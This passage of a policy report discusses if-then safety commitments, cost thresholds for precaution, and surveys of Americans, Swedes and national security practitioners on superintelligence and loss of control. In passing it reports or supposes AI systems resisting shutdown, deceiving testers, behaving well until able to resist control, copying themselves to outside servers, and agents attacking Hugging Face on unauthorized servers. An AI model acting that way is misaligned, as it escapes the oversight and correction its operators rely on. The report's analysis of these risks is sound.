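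Calling a policy "no regrets" can hide real disagreement, however. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's "no regrets" list also includes the widespread adoption of reliable AI tools, but they warn elsewhere that excessive adoption could gradually push people out of decision-making. Someone who takes that warning seriously might well regret the policy.

### Measures that wait for a trigger

Other precautions are too expensive to take just in case, but a government or company can promise to take them if a particular capability appears. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the form of such a promise: if an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are.

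In the essay's main example, the trigger is a model that could guide a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The person would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The developer could then release the model only in a form that reliably refused to give such advice, and would have to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, well enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

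People who think the capability is imminent can accept this promise because they expect the protections soon, and so can people who think it will never arrive, because they expect to pay only for the tests.

Suppose testing costs 0.1 and the government pays the other 1 only if the danger appears. Under the decision rule, preparation is then worthwhile if p × 30 exceeds 0.1 + p, or when p is above about 0.34%, roughly a tenth of the original threshold. This assumes perfect tests and enough warning. If starting late cut e from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold would rise to 1.1%.

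Developers can give themselves more time by setting the trigger below the dangerous level, but they still have to know how close a model is to that level. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make a real weapon with and without the model's help, but nobody should run it. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, or ask the model technical questions. A model may do badly because the testers questioned it clumsily, or well because it memorized the answers. The Carnegie Endowment essay concedes that tests will probably never rule out a dangerous capability completely.

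In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who also wrote the Carnegie essay, proposes six capabilities that might justify such commitments. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* discusses a treaty that would exempt current systems. Developers of more general systems would have to show a regulator that the risk of losing control is below, say, 0.002% a year, though nobody yet knows how to measure so small a risk for a system that has not been built.

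A trigger is also of little use if people move it when they reach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the triggers somebody might have written in 2020, such as an AI system appearing deceptive or pretending to share its developers' goals, and argues that systems have now met or nearly met them all. A defender of if-then commitments could reply that those would have been bad triggers, since a system can deceive people in a test and still be too weak to do much harm. But in 2030, developers could say the same about today's triggers.

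Voluntary promises have had mixed results. In 2024, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if its protections fell behind its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company has since dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI did act in September 2026, when it announced that GPT-6 Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reports that the company restricted the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI chose both the threshold and the response itself, whereas the Carnegie essay predicted that such commitments would need outside auditors and eventually regulation.

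### Tiny probabilities, expensive measures and empty plans

The decision rule seems to let anyone justify any expense by describing a large enough catastrophe. If L is ten billion, a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster justifies spending up to 3, which is three times the cost of the programme in the example. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger gets a man's wallet by promising him an astronomical reward.

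In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity. This may invite the objection that few people could defend a risk estimate anywhere near that precise.

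One reply is that taking a risk seriously requires much less than doing everything possible to prevent it. A one-in-ten-million chance of extinction might justify a small research group but not closing an industry. An unsupported story is also a poor guide to which action is safer, because somebody can tell an equally unsupported story in which the precaution causes the catastrophe. Choosing between the two stories requires evidence. The experts described in an earlier section disagree widely about superintelligence, but many of their estimates are far above one in a billion.

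Very low estimates can also be overconfident. Price recalls that NASA managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while the engineers Richard Feynman surveyed after the *Challenger* disaster put the risk at about one in 100. Suppose an official has an argument that the danger is one in a million, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case she would put the danger at 20%. Her overall estimate should be about 1%.

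In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that because the stakes are so high, people should have very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. That is a reasonable standard for dismissing the risk altogether, but it does not settle how much a government should spend.

Belief becomes important again when a measure is expensive. If a moratorium on advanced AI cost 20 and had the same effect as the programme in the example, it would be worthwhile only if p were above 67%. A sceptic and a believer could therefore agree on testers and reporting rules but disagree on the moratorium, which might be the only measure that worked. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call such measures "necessary bets", because a particular scenario may require them. They think it may be necessary to make these bets now, along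 with the "no regrets" measures, and describe the cost of acting now as relatively modest. That may be true of drafting a treaty, but it is hard to accept for preventing AGI worldwide, which they also recommend.

They have a better argument for preparing policies in advance. Policies that seem politically impossible can become acceptable within weeks, as happened during the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, and a government with a draft agreement could take advantage of such a moment. More modest measures, such as testing AI systems, may also narrow the disagreement. If testers find that systems resist shutdown, the sceptic has a reason to raise her estimate. Years of reassuring tests might lower the believer's, though he would have reason to be cautious, because a system might behave well only until it is powerful enough to resist control, which Bostrom calls the treacherous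 turn.

A government can also satisfy everyone by promising to "strengthen coordination" without preparing anything specific. But e may then be close to zero, and legislators may think the problem is under control. Neither the federation's menu of options nor CIGI's summary list gives a cost for any measure, so readers cannot use them to calculate whether a measure is worth adopting.

The remedy is to write plans that can clearly fail a test. In an exercise, the duty officer could receive a report at three in the morning that a model has copied itself to a commercial data centre, and observers could record how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to disconnect it. If nobody has that authority, even an official who thinks superintelligence is impossible should want to fix that, since an ordinary cyberattack could require the same order.

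## Whether the public thinks superintelligence is possible and near

Disbelief can explain why societies are unprepared only if many people doubt that anyone can build superintelligence. Surveys suggest that few Americans doubt this. But when sociologists asked Swedes similar questions in 2024, most answered that AI would never match people at every job or escape human control. The two publics may differ, but much of the contrast comes from how researchers asked the questions.

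### What Americans expect

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined it as machines that can do almost every economically relevant task better than the median person, which makes it a form of AGI. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their GovAI report, gives the median estimates as 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. At least three-quarters of respondents put the chance by 2068 at 70% or higher.

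The median for 2028 is close to 50%, so it may partly reflect people who say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. That explanation fits the answers for 2068 less well. People with a degree in computer science or engineering were somewhat more cautious about 2068, with a median of 73%.

Zhang and Dafoe also combined the answers using a method from an earlier survey of AI researchers, and found that the public saw an even chance by 2026 and the researchers by 2061. The researchers had been given a stricter definition, but Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained such a large gap, partly because a pilot survey with another definition had produced similar public forecasts. In 2026, machines still cannot do most manual work as well as a typical person, so the public's date looks too early, although this doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since it gave only an even chance.

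The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked about superintelligence by name. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2025) reports the answers of 1,099 US adults recruited from online panels between May and July 2023. Respondents could guess how many years away different kinds of AI were, or answer that they already existed or never would. The median guess was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

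Those medians leave out everyone who answered "never", which can make a public look more convinced than it is. Suppose the published median is five years. If 40 of 100 respondents said "never", about 30 expect superintelligence within five years, which is half of the remaining 60. If only ten said "never", about 45 do.

A later survey gives shares of all respondents. The polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted it for the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on advanced AI development. The firm questioned 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), describes "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's superintelligence. Respondents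 chose when such AI would exist from a list of dates that began with "already exists" and ended with "never" and "not sure".

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% of respondents expected superhuman AI within five years. The same share expected "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, within two years. Very few thought either would never exist.

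Asked in the same survey how development would turn out, 67% of respondents thought somebody would build superhuman AI, 23% thought something would prevent it, and 11% were unsure. The 23% includes both people who expect governments to stop it and people who expect the technology to fall short, so the share who think superhuman AI is impossible is presumably smaller.

### What Swedes expect

For the Swedish survey, reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025), three sociologists at Umeå University invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to answer online and posted a paper questionnaire to those who did not. About a quarter, 1,026 people, replied between June and October 2024.

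Of those who answered, 71.6% did not expect AI to produce machines that could do "all types of jobs" as well as people. 66.1% said AI would not lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control", and fewer than 10% expected such machines within ten years. Still, 82.6% of respondents expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs.

Neither question measures only whether people think superintelligence is feasible. "All types of jobs" includes nursing and the priesthood, and a person may think a machine could reason better than any scientist but could never comfort a dying patient. This may be why more Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected machines that could do every job (28%).

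Everyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible should answer no to the question about it, but so would Ruth, the retired engineer who trusts the off switch, and anyone who expects governments to ban it. The share of Swedes who think superintelligence is impossible is therefore at most the 66% who answered no, and could be far lower.

### Why the two countries seem to disagree

Part of the contrast comes from how researchers treat "never" answers. The AIMS medians exclude them. If Fors Connolly and colleagues had done the same, the median Swedish forecast for uncontrollable superintelligence would have been about 15 years. That is still three times the American figure for superintelligence, but it gives a very different impression from reporting that most Swedes say "never".

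How a survey offers "never" as an answer also matters. The Swedish questionnaire first asked whether each development would happen, and asked for a date only from people who said yes. The American surveys asked for the date right away. Asking when something will happen suggests that it will, which may make "never" feel like an awkward answer.

Anthis and colleagues asked both ways in a separate 2023 sample of 1,169 Americans, but about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. When they asked how many years away it was, 10% answered "never". When they asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 24% said it could not and 38% were not sure. Asking directly more than doubled the share of denials, but an effect of that size would not raise the very small share of American doubters in 2025 to two-thirds. The Swedish survey also had no "not sure" option, so some of its "no" answers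 may have come from people with no view.

Definitions probably account for more of the difference between the surveys. The American survey of 2025 asked about cognitive tasks, while the Swedish one asked about all jobs or about machines beyond control. Even specialists give very different answers depending on which of these questions they are asked. The gap in the 2017 survey that Yudkowsky cited appeared again in 2023, in the combined forecast of 2,778 AI researchers. They gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same odds that every occupation could be fully automated until 2116. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that their own question about jobs made Swedes more sceptical in the same way.

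Unlike the Swedes, Americans in the 2025 survey also read a description before they gave a date. It said that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The only critics it mentioned were those who warn of extreme risks, not those who doubt that superhuman AI can be built. Respondents did not simply repeat what they had read, since few of them thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, but the description may have made "never" seem like an odd answer.

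The samples also differ. People who join online panels may be more at ease with technology than people surveyed by post, but only a quarter of the invited Swedes replied, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. The American survey also came a year later, after more new AI products had come out.

There may still be a real difference between the two countries, but finding it would require asking the same question, with the same answer options, in both. None of these surveys covers China, where public opinion would be useful to know for anyone who thinks the two largest AI powers are racing.

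### Belief in general and doubt about particular skills

Americans sound much less convinced when pollsters ask about particular kinds of work. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens, between 31 March and 2 April, how AI compares with people who do various things professionally, and how it will compare in a decade. Each respondent saw 15 of 22 activities, including these:

| Activity | AI better now | AI better in a decade | AI worse in a decade | Not sure about the decade |
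|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% | 20% | 16% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% | 23% | 22% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% | 34% | 16% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% | 33% | 20% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% | 56% | 19% |
| Writing stand-up comedy | 8% | 10% | 49% | 23% |

These answers are hard to reconcile with the 2025 survey, in which 49% expected superhuman AI within five years. Anyone who expects superhuman AI by 2030 should also expect AI to run a business better than a professional by 2036, especially as the description in the 2025 survey mentioned the planning that a large business requires. Yet only 14% of respondents to the later survey expected AI to be better at running a business within ten years. The two surveys had different respondents and took place six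 months apart, but neither difference seems likely to explain such a large gap.

One possible explanation is that "superhuman AI" brings to mind films and news stories, while "running a business" makes people think of a manager they know. If so, many Americans accept superintelligence as a general idea without having thought about what it could do. A sceptic could also argue that people's answers about particular skills show what they really believe, while their general answers are closer to repeating what they have heard. The surveys don't provide enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

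Respondents also expected surprisingly little change in ten years. Slightly fewer thought AI would be better than professional translators by then than thought it already was, although the difference could easily be chance. They may think that AI is near its limits, or they may have given much the same answer to both questions.

### Polls on danger in the autumn of 2026

After several heads and employees of AI companies publicly warned about their own technology, American pollsters asked mostly about danger. Public First, a research firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who believed it almost certainly would, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one.

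Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33% saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computers and 65% for AI eliminating many jobs.

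Most of the difference between the headline figures of 33%, 63% and 73% comes from counting milder answers. In the Politico poll, 37% saw at least a significant risk, and in the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned. On all three measures, between a third and two-fifths of Americans were seriously worried.

These questions don't measure whether people think anyone can build a superintelligence. A person may fear that terrorists will use an ordinary AI model to design a pathogen, or that a government will connect a faulty one to its missiles. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. Even the 33% may have been thinking of existing systems, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July.

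Questions about losing control come closer to measuring whether people think superintelligence is possible. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* describes a poll of 1,004 registered voters, taken before the autumn warnings, in which 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. These answers show little more than that people have not ruled it out, since it would be odd to worry so much about something one thought impossible, but someone who gives it a 5% chance could reasonably be very concerned.

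Lack of concern is even weaker evidence of whether people think superintelligence is feasible, since Ruth and her neighbour would both be among the 25% in the Quinnipiac poll who were not worried about human survival.

Differences between the parties offer some evidence that believing superhuman AI will be built is separate from believing it is dangerous. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide in September, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. But in the 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, 65% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans thought somebody would build superhuman AI. The parties appear to disagree much more about the danger than about whether superhuman AI will be built,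 though the surveys were a year apart.

Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence could be developed one day, and then to say how good or bad its effects would be. This let people who doubted that it was possible still give a useful answer about the danger. In 2018, 34% expected harm, including 12% who thought the result could be extremely bad, possibly human extinction.

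The danger polls do not show a simple surge in fear after the September warnings either. Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share who said more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026). It was 53% at the end of September. The question is about daily life rather than human survival, and people may have become more worried about one without changing their minds about the other.

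### Polls on pace

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is moving too fast, 27% said the pace is about right, and 8% said it is too slow. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% said it was too fast, but 19% said they were not sure, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. In the AIMS survey, 69% supported a six-month pause. In the Politico poll, which asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, 48% wanted the pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% did not know. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. The CBS poll likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping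 it.

We can infer little from these answers about what people think of superintelligence. Someone can say that AI is moving too fast because they fear for their job or object to a new data centre nearby. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers. People can also want AI kept under human control without expecting that control to be lost.

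### Guesses, unfamiliar words and sponsors with a cause

Many respondents have probably never thought about these questions before a pollster asks them. In YouGov's spring survey, 26% said they never used AI tools. The Sentience Institute, which runs the AIMS survey, did not define "artificial general intelligence", "human-level AI" or "superintelligence" for respondents because it wanted to record what people already took the words to mean.

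The median respondent expected AGI in two years, three years before human-level AI, although researchers often use the two terms for much the same thing. The median respondent also expected human-level AI and superintelligence to arrive at the same time. Respondents may have thought "general" described a modest achievement. Whatever the reason, their forecast for AGI cannot be interpreted in the same way as an AI researcher's.

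People also tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them. In the AIMS survey, 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction and 57% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems. These add up to more than 100%, so some people must have agreed with both. Few of them are likely to have reconciled the two views on the spot, for example by fearing what human owners might do with an obedient machine. In the same survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question was worded in terms of opposition. If the 71% were all firm supporters, no more than 29% could have been opponents.

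Two of the American surveys came from organizations with a stake in the subject. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and the Sentience Institute used its results to urge policymakers to act on public concern. A sponsor mostly influences a survey by choosing the questions, what respondents read first and which results to headline. Having a stake is no reason to assume that either organization altered any numbers, and both published a good deal about their methods.

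Anthis and colleagues tested whether the arguments given in a survey question affected support for a six-month pause. Support was 69% when the original question gave the supporters' arguments and 66% when another version gave the critics' case, which suggests that the choice of arguments had little effect on views about a pause. Nobody has run the equivalent test on feasibility, in which some respondents would first read that companies are building superhuman AI and others that prominent researchers doubt it can be done.

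### Where disbelief is common

Firm disbelief in superintelligence seems to be a minority view in the United States. Few people choose "never" when a survey offers that option, and the 23% who expected something to prevent superhuman AI include people who expect governments to do so. Many more people think AI won't soon outdo professionals at business, ethics or comedy, and they usually far outnumber those who think it will.

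In a Bryson Gillette survey, the relationship between knowledge of AI and doubt about superhuman AI depended on how knowledge was measured. Among respondents who scored high on a test of what AI could already do, 15% expected something to prevent superhuman AI, compared with 31% of those with low scores. But among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 36% expected this, twice the share among people who claimed only a basic understanding. The test may partly measure belief in AI's abilities, because it gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Even so, these results don't justify assuming that doubters are simply the people who know least about AI.

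Sweden is harder to judge, since disbelief there could be anywhere below two-thirds. Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted their respondents into three groups by their patterns of answers. About 11% of Swedes were sceptics who expected little from AI, good or bad, and only a third of them expected even major medical advances. Another 42% expected both benefits and serious harm, and about two-thirds of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence.

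The largest group, 47%, were optimists. Nearly all expected medical breakthroughs and most expected higher living standards, but only 11% expected superintelligence to escape control. They tended to be better educated than the other two groups. Some optimists may think superintelligence is impossible, while others may think, like Ruth, that people will build it and stay in control.

Fors Connolly and colleagues worry that long-term safety could be underfunded if the public thinks superintelligence is unlikely. If many of the optimists are like Ruth, persuading them that superintelligence is possible would do little to prevent that.

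## Whether officials and legislators think it is possible and near

Most of the American national security practitioners who answered a confidential survey in 2026 expected AGI by 2035, and most expected superintelligence within ten years after that. But a count of public statements found only about 20 members of Congress who took even AGI seriously. The two groups may disagree, but people also speak more freely when they won't be named.

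### Official statements from 2009 to 2026

In 2009, AAAI, the scientific society behind the 2025 survey of researchers, asked a panel of leading AI researchers to consider the long-term future of their field. The panel met in California that February. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), report in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested reassuring people outside the field by telling them how unlikely such outcomes were. AAAI lists Oren Etzioni among the panel's members. He later argued that "canaries" would give ample warning of AGI.

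The panellists were researchers, but officials who wanted an expert opinion would have heard something similar. Horvitz and Selman note that AI scientists called their progress somewhat disappointing. The panel nevertheless recommended research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. It also wanted work on malicious software that uses AI, although the chairs knew of no case of it. The panellists could easily imagine that danger, so they were willing to prepare for it without waiting for evidence.

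In October 2016, the White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which describes a future in which people can no longer understand or control superintelligent machines and might even become extinct. The report does not call this impossible, but the council's technology committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy" (quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, 2016).

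The committee argued that the right policies for the near future would be almost the same whether or not these fears were justified. This argument resembles the view that preparation need not wait for agreement, but the committee used it to set the question aside. The argument works only if measures against today's harms also help with the later danger. Some would, such as better computer security, but a government could become very good at finding bias in loan decisions without knowing whether a system would resist being shut down.

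Britain went further in its *National AI Strategy* (September 2021), which said the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals conflict with what people want. The strategy promised to assess long-term risks and to treat AI, including more general AI, as a top-level security issue. But the subject did not dominate the strategy, whose contents list places long-term risk last before "Next steps", after commercialisation, trade and health. The wording also gives no probability of AGI, and someone who puts the chance at 2% could still take the risk seriously.

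A later UK government paper on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, noted a growing debate about "whether or when" AGI might arrive but did not take sides. It argued that a model could be risky without being AGI, and set out five scenarios for 2030.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with the European Union. They acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and that developers might have trouble controlling them. The declaration doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, so a government could sign it while thinking both impossible, which may have made it easier for so many countries to agree.

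In May 2025, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a budget conference that people had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but now expected it to do so in 2026. However, she was arguing for a more flexible budget, and a machine that approaches human reasoning could still be far from superintelligent.

The American defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 concerns danger more than timing. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) quotes the strategy's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department accepted that AI systems might not do what their operators want, but judged delay to be worse. In 2016, by contrast, White House officials doubted that the long-term danger should affect policy at all.

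Governments became much more willing to write about loss of control between 2009 and 2026. None of these official statements commits a government to believing that anyone can build a superintelligence. They also come from different governments and serve different purposes, so they are weak evidence that any particular official changed their mind.

### What national security practitioners expect

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, invited 350 practitioners to take a survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and 111 completed it. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Nearly half of those with government experience had worked at the Defence Department, about a third at the State Department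 and 17% in Congress.

The survey defined "AGI-like" systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" (artificial superintelligence) systems as significantly surpassing humans in all domains. The second definition is close to Bostrom's and, unlike the Swedish question, does not assume that such a system would escape control.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked each respondent for a best guess and for plausible early and late dates. The median best guess for AGI was 2032, with 63% of respondents expecting it by then and 80% by 2035. The median date for the move from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, and 81% expected it within ten years of AGI.

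Twenty respondents, or 18% if all 111 answered the question, said that this move would never happen. As in Sweden, this share is only an upper limit on firm disbelief, because some of the twenty may expect governments to prevent superintelligence. The published median may also exclude these answers, and including them as later than any date could move the median several years later.

Respondents agreed much less about danger. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of them put it at 10% or higher. But the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and two officials at opposite ends of that range could agree on a timeline and still want very different plans. Respondents also disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, with 39% confident, 39% sceptical and only 5% very confident.

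Respondents also estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050. About a quarter put it at 10% or higher, and most gave a lower figure, typically between 1% and 5%. A majority put the chance of human extinction within fifty years below 1%. Since the typical estimate for loss of control was much higher, many respondents must think people would probably survive it.

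They may also have had something fairly modest in mind. The phrase "operates outside human control" could describe a superintelligence that nobody can stop, or an agent that runs for a weekend on servers it is not authorized to use. OpenAI's agents had arguably already fit the second description by the time the survey closed, but the company did not disclose this until several days later.

The most widely quoted finding is that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That percentage covers only the 56 people, half the sample, who gave a definite answer to both questions, so it does not show that most of the sample thought their government was taking an unacceptable risk. Another 24% of respondents said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level.

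Of those 56 people, about 25 (45%) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, so they clearly thought it was too high. Another 22 put it in a lower range and nine put it in the same range. Those nine cannot be classified, because someone who estimates the risk at 2% and accepts 4% could have chosen the same range twice. The 25 are a remarkable number of national security practitioners, but not a majority. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that "most" respondents think current risk already exceeds their own threshold. The question also covered the whole period to 2050, not just current risk.

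Although these practitioners believed that superintelligence is coming, they were more concerned about other threats. When they ranked the threats AI poses to national security, 72% put deliberate misuse by adversaries in their top three and 51% included automated disinformation. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI, the leading answer closest to loss of control, came joint third with 39%. A sceptic about superintelligence could also rank misuse and disinformation first.

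Some respondents rejected the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". One wrote that they were not useful ideas for making policy, and another wrote that the government could improve its capabilities without taking a view on whether AGI was likely. Several thought companies change the definitions to attract investment, as Salvaggio also complains.

### How far to trust the survey

IST recruited respondents through its professional networks and then asked them to suggest others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this probably attracted people who already consider AI important. The sample is consistent with this, since 93% of respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55% listed technology or technology policy as an area of expertise. A logistics officer who dismisses AGI was unlikely to be invited, and less likely to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions for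 $150.

If 80% of the 111 respondents expected AGI by 2035, that is about 89 people. The share among all 350 people invited would then be 25% if none of the 239 who did not respond expected it too, and 94% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, and the true figure for those invited is probably much closer to 80% than to 25%. This range does not cover the many officials who were not invited.

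The survey's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, also has a stake. One of its staff advised on the survey and, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), recommended policies at the launch event. However, the Forecasting Research Institute helped design the questions, and two of its staff helped write the report. The report describes its methods in detail, including the number of inconsistent answers.

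The presentation is a bigger problem than the data. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their median estimate was 33%, so the typical respondent thought people would probably stay in control.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also write that the timelines are close to those of professional forecasters. They cite forecasts from the AI Futures Project and a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, both of which are early. In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute's own expert panel gave a median of 2050 for AGI. The panel's definition was stricter in some ways, but a gap of 18 years is hard to call close.

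In their written comments, respondents almost universally agreed that the national security community underestimates how fast AI is progressing. One wrote that it "does not yet feel the AGI". Yet the members of that community who answered the survey expected AGI within about six years. The sample may be biased, and their colleagues may really be more sceptical. Or many of those colleagues may privately expect the same thing while each assumes that the others do not, which would be the pluralistic ignorance Yudkowsky described. Asking a random sample of officials for their own forecasts, and for their guesses at their colleagues' forecasts, would help tell these explanations apart.

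### Whether practitioners think they are ready

The survey's respondents do not think the government is ready. They most often named speed of response as the biggest gap in defending against AI threats (59%), followed by legal and regulatory frameworks (48%) and coordination between government and companies (38%). "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another complained that colleagues think they have time to plan but are slow at planning.

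Many of the written comments were about expertise. Respondents wrote that senior officials cannot tell a company's marketing from technical fact, and that the government depends on the same companies to explain what their products do. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, considers this one of the report's main findings, since officials who cannot measure a model's abilities have to take the developer's word for them. This affects belief as well as preparedness, because sceptical and convinced officials may both be relying on companies' sales claims, and neither group has a good way to find out who is right.

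Forty-two people answered a separate section on cybersecurity, which included a question about whether operators could regain control of an AI agent that exceeded its limits. No respondent was highly confident. About a quarter were somewhat confident, a similar share were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that respondents "were clear" that no institution would have a process for turning a sign of losing control into a decision. This finding comes from optional written comments, which the researchers summarized with the help of a language model and then checked themselves. One respondent mentioned "little to no legal frameworks or guidelines for use", and another expected signals but doubted that officials would be prepared for what followed. The survey did not ask everyone whether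 such a process exists, so the percentage who think there is none is unknown.

A percentage might not be very useful here anyway, because one official who knows who would take an emergency call is better evidence of whether a procedure exists than fifty who have never heard of one. Respondents might also be unaware of a classified plan. But a plan that experienced practitioners have never heard of may not work well in an emergency that involves several agencies and a private company.

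Respondents were divided on how to balance speed and safety, with 38% choosing a balanced approach, 32% leaning towards safety and 29% leaning towards speed. Only 10% chose general-purpose systems with high autonomy as the kind of AI the country should prioritize, though most expected such systems to arrive within a decade. These systems are the closest to what the leading developers are trying to build.

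### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Local officials seem much less engaged with the subject. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in the spring of 2022 and another 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. A nonprofit that specializes in polling local officials drew random samples for both surveys, which makes the results easier to generalize than IST's.

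The survey's questions were mainly about what AI would do between 2025 and 2050, and none covered whether or when anyone would build AGI. Of the respondents, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 62% faster innovation. Only one question covered a longer period, and it was about whether AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be good or bad. The share expecting a positive effect fell from 37% in 2022 to 22% in 2023, while the share expecting a negative one rose from 35% to 55%.

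That is a large change in one year, and it suggests that a striking product can change officials' minds about the distant future, though Hatz and colleagues note that other events that year may have contributed. The change does not show that more officials came to believe in superintelligence. Someone who had just read a fluent but completely false chatbot answer could become pessimistic about the rest of the century without thinking that machines will ever surpass people.

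Support for government regulation of AI also rose, from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. So worries about privacy, jobs and elections were enough for officials to support new legal powers.

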